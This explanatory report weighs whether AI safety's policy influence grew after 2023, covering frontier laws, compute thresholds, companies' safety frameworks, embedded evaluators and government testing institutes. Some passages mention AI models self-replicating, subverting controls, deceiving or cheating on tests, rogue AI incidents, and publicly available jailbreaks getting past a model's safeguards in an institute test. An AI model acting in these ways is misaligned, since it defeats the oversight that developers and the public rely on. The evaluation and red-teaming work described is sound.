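# Evidence that AI safety influence grew rather than shrank after 2023

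## The claim that AI safety lost influence, and how to test it

AI safety is both a political cause and a field of research into how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. The AI safety community consists of the researchers, non-profits, funders and allied officials whose main concern is severe or catastrophic harm, such as an AI model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. In 2023, heads of government and the leading AI companies listened to this community. Many observers believe that it has lost influence since then, as large companies, national governments and security agencies took over AI policy. Others conclude that its influence grew, based on the laws, testing bodies and company policies that have appeared since 2023.

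### 2023 as the baseline

The AI safety community has no membership list or clear boundaries. A writer in Tech Policy Press traces it to older organisations concerned with long-term risks, and finds members in many countries and disciplines, with differing financial stakes in AI. Many came through effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good. Kate Gage's *The AI Factions* (2026) lists AI safety as one of six factions in American AI politics, separate from AI ethics, which deals more with present harms such as discrimination, and from the AI populists, who often campaign on the same side as AI safety.

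The first landmark of 2023 was *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published on 22 March. Its signatories, who now number more than 31,000, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. No laboratory paused. The letter also listed minimum demands that got far less attention: regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, watermarks for synthetic content, auditing and certification, liability for harm, public funding for safety research, and institutions able to handle economic and political disruption. These demands are a better measure of influence than the pause because one can look for most of them in later laws.

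On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, appeared before a Senate subcommittee. In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), he urged the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for models above a certain capability threshold. According to the law firm Pillsbury, senators of both parties, including Richard Durbin and Lindsey Graham, backed a new federal agency for AI at the hearing. Two weeks later, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, among the signatories, along with Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, but Meta's leaders did not sign.

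President Biden's Executive Order 14110 followed on 30 October, two days before Britain opened the first international AI safety summit. The order came closest to a binding rule. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that lets the president direct industry for national defence (Federal Register, 2023). Developers of the largest models had to tell the government about their training runs, their safety test results, and how they protected their model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need to copy it). Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those too. Nobody needed permission to train or release a model. The influence of 2023 therefore amounted, at its height, to signatures, hearings and a reporting duty that the next president could cancel.

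### The case for decline

The setbacks began within three weeks. Altman had told the Senate that a non-profit board controlled OpenAI, that most directors were independent and held no equity, and that their legal duty was to the mission of safe AI. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Almost the entire staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the main investor, offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted him out gave up their seats. The board never gave safety as its reason, but that hardly weakens the argument that safety lost influence, because a body designed to put the mission above money had used its strongest power and lost.

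President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as he later reported to Congress in the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). Three days later he signed a new order, printed in the Federal Register (2025), that made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It required officials to review all agency actions taken under Biden's order and suspend, revise or rescind any that hindered that policy.

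Official language also changed. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Laura Caroli describes how the word "safety" dropped out of the names of the international summits and of the British and American testing institutes. A writer in Lawfare finds the same change in a G7 statement on AI, which raised concerns about power grids and missing the technological revolution but left out AI-assisted biological threats. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, reports that when Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he and three other executives now urged a hands-off approach. Altman said that mandatory government approval before release would be "disastrous" for the American lead, according to GigaLaw's *OpenAI's CEO Reverses Course, Calls AI Regulation 'Disastrous'*. In *Two Years Ago Today in AI History*, Gary Marcus (2025), who had testified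 beside Altman in 2023, called the change an about-face.

A year earlier, the economist Tyler Cowen had declared the contest over. In a column excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *The death of the AI safety movement?* (2024), he dated the movement's peak to the pause letter. As evidence of its decline, he cited a guidance document from Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's working group, which favoured federal research money and the American lead over China, and the release of stronger models by four competing companies that spring. Cowen thought the campaign to hold AI back was finished, but he expected safety work to continue. In the fuller version, The Irish Times' *To make artificial intelligence safer, use it more* (2024), he called May 2024 both the month the movement died and the month the real work of making AI safer began.

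Anton Leicht's *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, written after the Paris summit of February 2025, offers the most developed explanation of the decline. Leicht argues that in 2023 politicians knew they did not understand AI, so they wanted experts to explain it and took their policy advice along with the explanation. He argues that this worked only once, because by 2025 politicians had their own views and anyone could look up which side the experts had taken on SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

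That left ordinary politics, for which Leicht thought the community was badly equipped. Voters told pollsters they approved of safety rules but never ranked them among their priorities. Republicans associated the cause with Biden, and Democrats had not taken it up. The demands were also too burdensome to pass quietly through Congress with votes from both parties. Leicht even warned against pursuing state laws, because he doubted they would change what developers did and expected opponents to blame the movement for every unpopular clause. Some people working on AI safety policy accepted much of this diagnosis. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, Jess Whittlestone advised colleagues, among other things, to draft rules that no legislature would yet pass, so that the rules would be ready when the political mood changed.

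### The case for growth

Caroli's CSIS study, which runs to June 2026, provides the legal evidence that safety's influence grew. She compared nine sets of rules for frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models: six American state bills, the European Union's code of practice, a set of voluntary commitments and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine include four duties for developers: writing a safety framework (a policy for finding, measuring and reducing catastrophic risks), publishing it, assessing the risks of their models, and taking steps to reduce them. Safety measures were therefore spreading through legislation even as officials used the word "safety" less. But Caroli also reports evidence for the opposing view, because the most demanding proposals failed and the ones that became law were those closest to what companies already did.

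Even the White House partly reversed course. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, and in June Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the order expands voluntary national security oversight of advanced models, stops short of licensing, and includes some tasks similar to those in the order Trump had revoked.

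*Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) covers the political half of the claim by following campaign money. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political fund that may spend without limit so long as it does not give to candidates. It started in 2025 to discourage AI regulation, with more than $100 million from technology investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In the third quarter of 2026 it reported no new donations, and Brockman had withdrawn a further $25 million after protests from OpenAI's staff. Hashim and Irwin favour the explanation that voters overwhelmingly want regulation after months of incidents with rogue AI systems.

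The November midterms partly bore them out. By Gage's count, safety and populist funds together outspent the industry's side by $44.4 million to $27.9 million, and 56 per cent of voters in an NBC exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Sean Spicer (2026), in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026*, conceded that his party had lost ground on AI safety. This weakens Leicht's point that voters do not care enough, but by less than it may appear. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, stresses anger over data centres, and a voter who opposes one near home may have no opinion about biological weapons.

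The funds are also hard to classify. Hashim and Irwin count Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance as safety groups, while Gage counts them as populist. The two funds had the best record of the season, since all eleven candidates they targeted lost. But Alex Bores, whom the safety groups championed, lost his New York primary.

By summer 2026 Leicht had changed his forecast. In *The Flood*, he predicts that AI safety will become a mainstream concern and that employees of AI companies, newly rich from stock market listings, will donate large sums to it. He now worries that most of the money will go to a handful of organisations that share a single strategy and will be easy for opponents to attack.

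### Access, agenda, text and conduct

Cowen and Caroli can both be right, because they measure different things. There are at least four kinds of influence over policy. Access means officials and companies consult the AI safety community. Agenda means the risks it cares about are the ones under discussion. Text means it shapes what the rules say, and conduct means it shapes what developers do.

The four do not always rise and fall together. In May 2023 access and agenda were very high, but Congress passed nothing. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports that Altman expected Congress to set a "basic framework" after that month's hearing. More than three years later, he was still waiting. In 2025 the federal agenda had shifted to competition with China, yet California and New York enacted frontier AI laws. State legislators do not answer to the White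 House, and the absence of a federal law gave them a reason to act.

In September 2026, AI safety advocates' access to government diverged from their influence on the public agenda. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the administration was attacking effective altruists for promoting AI "doom" while public concern about AI risk grew.

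Written rules can also expand without changing what companies do. A law that copies existing company practice makes the practice harder to abandon, but may change nothing else. Companies can change their behavior without any written rule, too. According to Fortune (2026), Altman said in July 2026 that OpenAI had made "many changes" during talks with the Trump administration before the wide release of its GPT-5.6 models. He did not say what the changes were. It is also not obvious that safety advocates deserve the credit, since the officials in the talks were the commerce and treasury secretaries.

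### Five questions for each case

A fair test therefore has to go measure by measure, with the same questions each time.

1. Who proposed it first? A rule that safety advocates demanded years before officials took it up is better evidence of their influence than one that a company or a security agency devised for its own purposes.
2. How much of the proposal survived? Dilution is the loss of duties, scope or penalties between the proposal and the adopted form.
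3. What force does it have? The range runs from a pledge that a company can drop at will to a law with fines and a regulator willing to impose them.
4. Did conduct change? This is the hardest to establish, because a developer may have been about to do the same thing anyway.
5. Has it lasted? A measure may have to survive lobbying, a change of government, competition between companies, and serious incidents.

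Executive Order 14110 does well on the first three questions. The pause letter's signatories had asked for tracking of powerful AI systems and computing clusters, and the order made reporting on both compulsory. It fails on the last question because it lasted less than fifteen months.

Narrowing a bill can repair it, so a count of deleted clauses is not a reliable measure of dilution. The CSIS study describes two deletions from New York's RAISE Act that had different effects. An early version singled out models made by distillation, the technique of training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Little was lost when legislators removed that clause, because developers might have made equally powerful small models by another technique and escaped the bill. Legislators also removed protection for whistleblowers, an inexpensive and widely supported safeguard, which weakened the bill.

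### Training compute as a legal trigger

Every frontier law needs a line between the models it covers and the rest. Legislators have mostly drawn it by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. For a standard language model a good approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers the model learns, and tokens are the fragments of words in its training text. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 operations.

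That falls just under the threshold in Biden's order, which was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The threshold for clusters, in the Federal Register text, was a capacity of 10^20 operations per second. Writers often confuse this speed with the total number of operations used in training, as Caroli does in a gloss. A cluster with exactly that capacity, running at its theoretical maximum, would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations.

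Legislators favor thresholds based on training compute because a developer can calculate compute before training starts, whereas dangerous abilities can be found only by testing an existing model. A compute threshold also exempts universities and small firms, which cannot afford runs of that size. The 10^26 figure remained in use after the order that introduced it ended, and it became the reference point for most of the state bills.

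A compute threshold measures an input, which is a weakness because a model below the threshold can match older ones above it as training methods improve. Newsom gave the danger of small models as a reason for his veto. Where the threshold is set also matters a great deal. European legislators set theirs at 10^25 operations and let officials designate smaller models individually. In May 2026, according to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI estimated that three notable models exceeded 10^26 and about fifteen more lay between 10^25 and 10^26, so the higher threshold would cover three models and the lower one roughly eighteen. The American state laws also consider revenue, and their heavier duties apply only to developers that have a frontier model and more than $500 million in annual revenue.

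### An example developer

Penalties are hard to compare because some laws set a fixed sum and others a share of revenue or training cost. Suppose a developer has annual revenue of $10 billion, twenty times the revenue threshold for a large frontier developer, and has just spent $500 million on a training run of more than 10^26 operations. A fine of $1 million would be 0.01 per cent of its annual revenue, or about 53 minutes' worth. A fine of 10 per cent of the training cost would be $50 million, and a fine of 3 per cent of revenue would be $300 million, more than half the cost of the run.

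## The AI companies' own safety frameworks

AI companies had begun to write rules for themselves two years before any American state enacted a frontier AI law. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes these safety frameworks as a foundation for the later laws in California, New York and the European Union. The frameworks are a good place to look for the safety community's influence, and also for its loss, because the companies have since rewritten the clauses that could have burdened them most.

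### How a framework works

A framework is a series of if-then promises. The developer first sets a capability threshold, an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as giving someone with an undergraduate science degree real help in making a biological weapon. The developer then tests new models for signs of that ability. A test can show only what the testers managed to get the model to do, so if they don't try hard, the model looks safer than it is.

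Once a model reaches the threshold, or the developer can no longer rule out that it has, the developer must put safeguards in place. Some, such as classifiers (separate programs that screen conversations for dangerous requests and answers), restrict what users can do with the model. Others protect the model's weights from theft.

Most of the argument over frameworks has been about what a developer must do when a model is ready before its safeguards are. A strict framework requires the developer to stop training or hold back the release, while a loose one requires it to explain why it went ahead.

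### One threshold from start to finish

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them, and the fourth concerns automated research. Anthropic worries that a model able to speed up AI development could bring on all the other dangers very quickly.

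Anthropic will treat this fourth threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. It will also treat the threshold as met if AI progress reaches double its normal rate, or Anthropic expects it to, provided that automation is a plausible cause and further acceleration is likely.

Double the normal rate means two years' progress in one. Because progress in AI multiplies, this is a steeper demand than it sounds. Suppose that developers normally use three times more computing power each year and also learn to use it three times more efficiently. Their effective scale then grows by

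3 × 3 = 9 times in one year, and 9 × 9 = 81 times in two.

A developer would have to achieve the 81-fold growth in a single year. Doubling every researcher's output might not be enough, because progress does not necessarily double when effort does.

At this threshold Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It also plans to do ambitious security research, check systematically whether its models have the goals it intended, and improve its in-house search for jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its safeguards. It will publish a risk report and have at least one outside body review it.

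Anthropic also publishes a stricter set of recommendations for the whole industry. Under these recommendations, a developer should be able to argue convincingly that nobody could use its models to cause a catastrophe, not even its own chief executive or a user backed by a powerful state. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard unilaterally.

If the safeguards fall short, Anthropic has committed to delay only when it has a clear lead and no competitor will soon have a comparable model, or when it has strong evidence that every competitor at this level can show that catastrophic risk is contained. Neither condition applies when a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in that case, but it has not promised to. Rivals are usually close. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the leading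 American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes an amended prospectus of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on the models and the pace of progress it expects, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had reported that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Both statements can be true because the threshold's definition covers expected as well as observed progress.

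In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Crossing the threshold made outside review mandatory for any heavily redacted risk report, but it did not by itself require Anthropic to stop anything.

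### From METR's proposal to the Seoul commitments

The idea for these frameworks came from the safety community. METR began as ARC Evals, a team at the non-profit Alignment Research Center. In early 2023 it tested whether GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude could copy themselves and acquire resources without human help. Neither could, but the tests led to the question of what a developer should do when a model can. The team proposed a "responsible scaling policy", in which a developer states what level of ability its present protections can handle and at what point it would stop until those protections improve.

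Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023 and credited ARC Evals with originating the approach. It modeled its AI Safety Levels on biosafety levels, the grades of precaution that laboratories use for dangerous germs. According to GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

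OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, which graded models from low to critical in four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI would release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was medium or lower, and would develop it further only if that risk was high or lower. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 was more tentative. It named "critical capability levels" and possible safeguards, but the system was not yet working, and the company aimed to have it ready by early 2025.

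Governments then took up the idea. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, brokered by the British and South Korean governments. Each company promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds. Four more companies signed later, and twelve of the twenty had published a framework by December 2025, according to METR.

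Sixteen companies had signed up to an idea from one small non-profit within eight months. Few policy proposals spread so quickly. The frameworks are strong evidence that the idea came from the safety community, but weaker evidence that it binds companies, which faced no penalty for signing and doing nothing. Ten months after the deadline, eight signatories had published nothing that METR counted as a safety framework.

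### What the companies changed

Anthropic keeps a changelog in the policy itself, so its revisions are the easiest to follow clause by clause.

| Subject | Earlier rule | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Pause development and deployment | Delay only in two situations that depend on competitors (February 2026) |
| Models able to replicate on their own | Automatic trigger for stronger safeguards | Checkpoint that prompts further testing (October 2024) |
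| Longest gap between full evaluations | Three months | Six months (October 2024) |
| Tests for the next safety level | Ready by the time a model reaches the current level | No such commitment (March 2025) |
| Theft by insiders | Only highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders out of scope | All sophisticated or state-compromised insiders out of scope (May 2025) |
| Choice of outside reviewers | No approval by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company | Approval by the trust, which can also demand a review (April 2026) |
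| Unredacted risk reports | Open to all staff with regular clearance | Open to at least 200 employees (July 2026) |

Some of the early changes followed Anthropic's own lapses. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admits that in the first year it finished one round of evaluations three days late. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of many attempts. In one area, the tests weren't designed to establish the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic considered the risk minimal, and in the next version it doubled the interval between evaluations and dropped the fixed margin. It argued that tight deadlines led to rushed tests and that the science could not support a precise margin. These arguments are reasonable, but the policy does little to constrain Anthropic if the company can loosen requirements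 it has failed to meet.

The insider clause raises the same doubt. Anthropic narrowed its security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before first applying it, to Claude Opus 4. It argued that people trying to make weapons were more likely to jailbreak the model than to steal it. Yet applying the standard to Opus 4 was also the best early evidence that a framework could change conduct. Anthropic could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon, so it released the model with stricter classifiers and tighter security, as the policy required.

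Anthropic removed the pause clause from its safety framework in February 2026. Two weeks earlier, it had judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the research threshold then in force, the ability to automate entry-level AI research. Anthropic added that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgement than it liked. The current threshold is much higher, because a model must be able to replace the whole research staff or double progress, but a separate sabotage threshold covers some less capable models.

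Anthropic justified the rewrite by arguing that one developer cannot make the industry safe. If it paused while others carried on, it said, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic also wrote that this situation had not yet arisen, which means it gave up the promise before the promise had required any sacrifice.

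PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's original promise to pause training temporarily if its models became too capable for its safety procedures. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many close observers outside the company believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such commitments worthless. Even *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong that explains the change, accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had made a commitment it could not back out of. A critic there replied that Anthropic's employees had said exactly this more than a dozen times.

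Anthropic replaced the pause clause with duties to disclose. It publishes a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls public goals rather than hard commitments. The goals still have substance. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic said that by January 2027 it would build a system at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for each jailbreak they find. The system was to target the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as complete on 6 October, almost three months early. Anthropic assessed the result itself, by comparing the system with bounties on its biological weapons classifiers.

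OpenAI had made its framework conditional ten months before Anthropic did. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* highlighted a provision added in April 2025, under which OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and satisfy itself that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

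Google DeepMind had moved in the same direction that February, when it described some safeguards as recommendations for the industry collectively, arguing that they do little good if only one developer adopts them. So within about a year, all three leading developers had tied part of their frameworks to what competitors do. Their shared argument is serious, and it also supports binding law. Anthropic draws that conclusion itself when it writes that third-party oversight of all frontier developers is probably the best way to put its recommendations into effect.

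OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also reduced the tracked categories to three and dropped persuasion, which OpenAI argued did not meet its definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was unconvinced, and pointed out that the old critical level for persuasion had described a model able to persuade almost anyone to act on a belief contrary to their own interests. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* finds the new structure more sensible and welcomes the attention to misaligned models inside the company. But it concludes that the document "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI did not state how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

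OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was still in use in the summer of 2026. In May OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework showing how it complies with Californian and European law, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation, including practices that go beyond the law. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. Critical is the highest level, which requires safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI announced this within a day of reaching the conclusion. But OpenAI itself had written the threshold, run the tests and chosen the response. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, had also already accused it of releasing an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the framework required.

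### Outside grades

In December 2025 the non-profit SaferAI scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ran from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that combined the best existing practices from all twelve would have scored only 52 per cent, so the low scores reflect weaknesses across the field as well as differences between companies.

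The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers conduct as well as text. Reviewers grade each company on 37 indicators in six domains, on the American scale in which an A is worth 4.0 points and an F nothing. Safety frameworks are one domain, with four indicators. The July 2026 edition had these results:

| Company | Overall grade | Overall score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
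|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

Of the eight companies that also had a grade from the previous winter, four received a lower grade, three received the same grade, and only Meta received a higher one. Mistral, which signed the Seoul commitments, came last. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause.

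The institute published the 2023 pause letter and wants stricter rules, so it is not neutral. Its ranking is more informative than its letter grades, which depend on how strict the reviewers are. The three leading companies score higher on their frameworks than on existential safety, which suggests that the reviewers have more confidence in the companies' procedures than in their ability to control the most powerful systems those procedures are meant for.

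Reviewers score the content of these frameworks much more often than they score whether companies comply with them. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year to check whether it followed its main procedural commitments, but the review does not consider whether the company's judgements about risk were right.

### Anthropic's training delay

By late 2026 developers were slowing down even though no framework compelled them to. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports Altman saying that the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) in September that temporary changes of pace were a good first step. But he wanted slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify instead of ad hoc decisions.

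On 30 November Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. Anthropic had decided that the next generation needed a higher standard of alignment and security than the company then had, and it wanted time to improve both. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and he called six weeks very substantial in such a close race.

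The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagreed about the effect of the delay. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that in the group's model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5 to 7 per cent of its length. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The postponement is so short because Anthropic delayed one training run but continued its research, so its staff could keep improving methods for that run and later ones.

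Amodei also announced a measure that may matter more, an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to research more capable ones. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept this up throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants legislators to require would delay research automation by about two months and white-collar automation by three and a half to five months.

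Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days. They explain that researchers keep using the best model already in service during the wait, and that this model is only slightly behind the new one. They used the AI Futures Project's model too, so their figures are not an independent check.

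Amodei's stated aim, however, was to have better security and alignment in place when training began, so days of delay are a poor measure of success. Six weeks of work on those could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrived on almost the same date. Roger Dearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. But Anthropic itself will judge whether the safeguards improved enough to justify starting in January.

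The delay counts in favour of growing influence on companies' conduct. In November 2026 Anthropic held back a training run because its protections were not good enough. Its 2023 policy had required roughly this, but Anthropic had dropped the requirement nine months earlier. It therefore delayed the run by choice, under a standard it had only recently set for itself. The next time a rival is close behind, the company could weigh the same facts and go ahead with the training.

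### Assessors inside the companies

The most important change of late 2026 may be the arrival of outside evaluators, because a framework that a company judges for itself depends on the company's honesty. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic reasoned that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help attackers or competitors, but that it can let outsiders see the evidence and report their conclusions. It had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

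Sizov (2026) reports in *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look Under the Hood*, a Ukrainian news report, that six METR researchers have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues, and compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

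METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first large assessment to appear after the announcement, showed how much redaction can matter. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, a much wider power than the narrow categories. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. That worry is legitimate, and in research on faster AI progress the evidence and the trade secrets are often the same. Readers still have to take METR's conclusions largely on trust, but they are better off than when they had only Anthropic's word, because METR listed the important evidence it could not discuss and published its disagreement about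 the July models.

OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them or on their successors. Apollo's access is limited to an agreed scope, but it has the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and cheating by its models.

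Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors and credits OpenAI for acting voluntarily. But he concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's 12 September pledge to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. OpenAI presents the pilots as fulfilling the White House Accord and does not mention Altman's stronger pledge.

Before either arrangement began, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned that such schemes may achieve little if assessors lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. METR's access at Anthropic is far better than anything outsiders had in 2023. It is harder to judge how much influence the findings have. An assessor can embarrass a company by publishing, but the company still decides whether to train or release a model, and OpenAI's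 pilots will lapse within months unless it renews them.

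## Government safety institutes and their international network

METR and Apollo Research now work inside AI companies by invitation. Governments began building their own testing teams three years ago. These safety institutes test advanced AI models and study their risks, and nine countries and the European Union now belong to a network of them. The American institute is an especially good test of whether AI safety influence lasts, because Trump inherited it from Biden and no statute protected it.

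### From Bletchley to San Francisco

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration with the European Union that recognised the potential for catastrophic harm from the most capable models. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had set up a task force with £100 million that year, and then turned it into the AI Safety Institute. Its chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, had called in April 2023 for a slowdown in the race to "God-like AI".

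The Biden administration announced an American institute the same week and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops measurement standards. In April 2024 the institute appointed Paul Christiano as its head of AI safety. Christiano had founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. The safety community therefore had people in senior posts at both institutes, which is stronger access than testifying at a hearing.

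At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments agreed to link their institutes. The resulting network first met in San Francisco that November, about two weeks after Trump won the presidential election. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States.

### What happens in a pre-release test

In a pre-release test, a developer lets an institute use a nearly finished model, usually remotely so that the weights stay with the company. The testers ask the model hard questions about biology and chemistry, give it hacking and programming tasks in an isolated environment, compare its scores with those of earlier models, and try to jailbreak it. They then send their findings to the developer, which decides whether to change anything.

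Some tests use versions of the model with reduced safeguards, according to The AI Tea's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing*. Testers can learn little about a model's knowledge of pathogens if it refuses to discuss them. Government testers can also work with secret information about weapons and cyberattacks, which most outside evaluators cannot. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that the American institute would test those companies' models in classified environments.

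In November 2024, the British and American institutes published their first joint test, of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had already released in October. The test covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. The American team tried jailbreaks that anyone could find online, and most of them got past the model's built-in safeguards.

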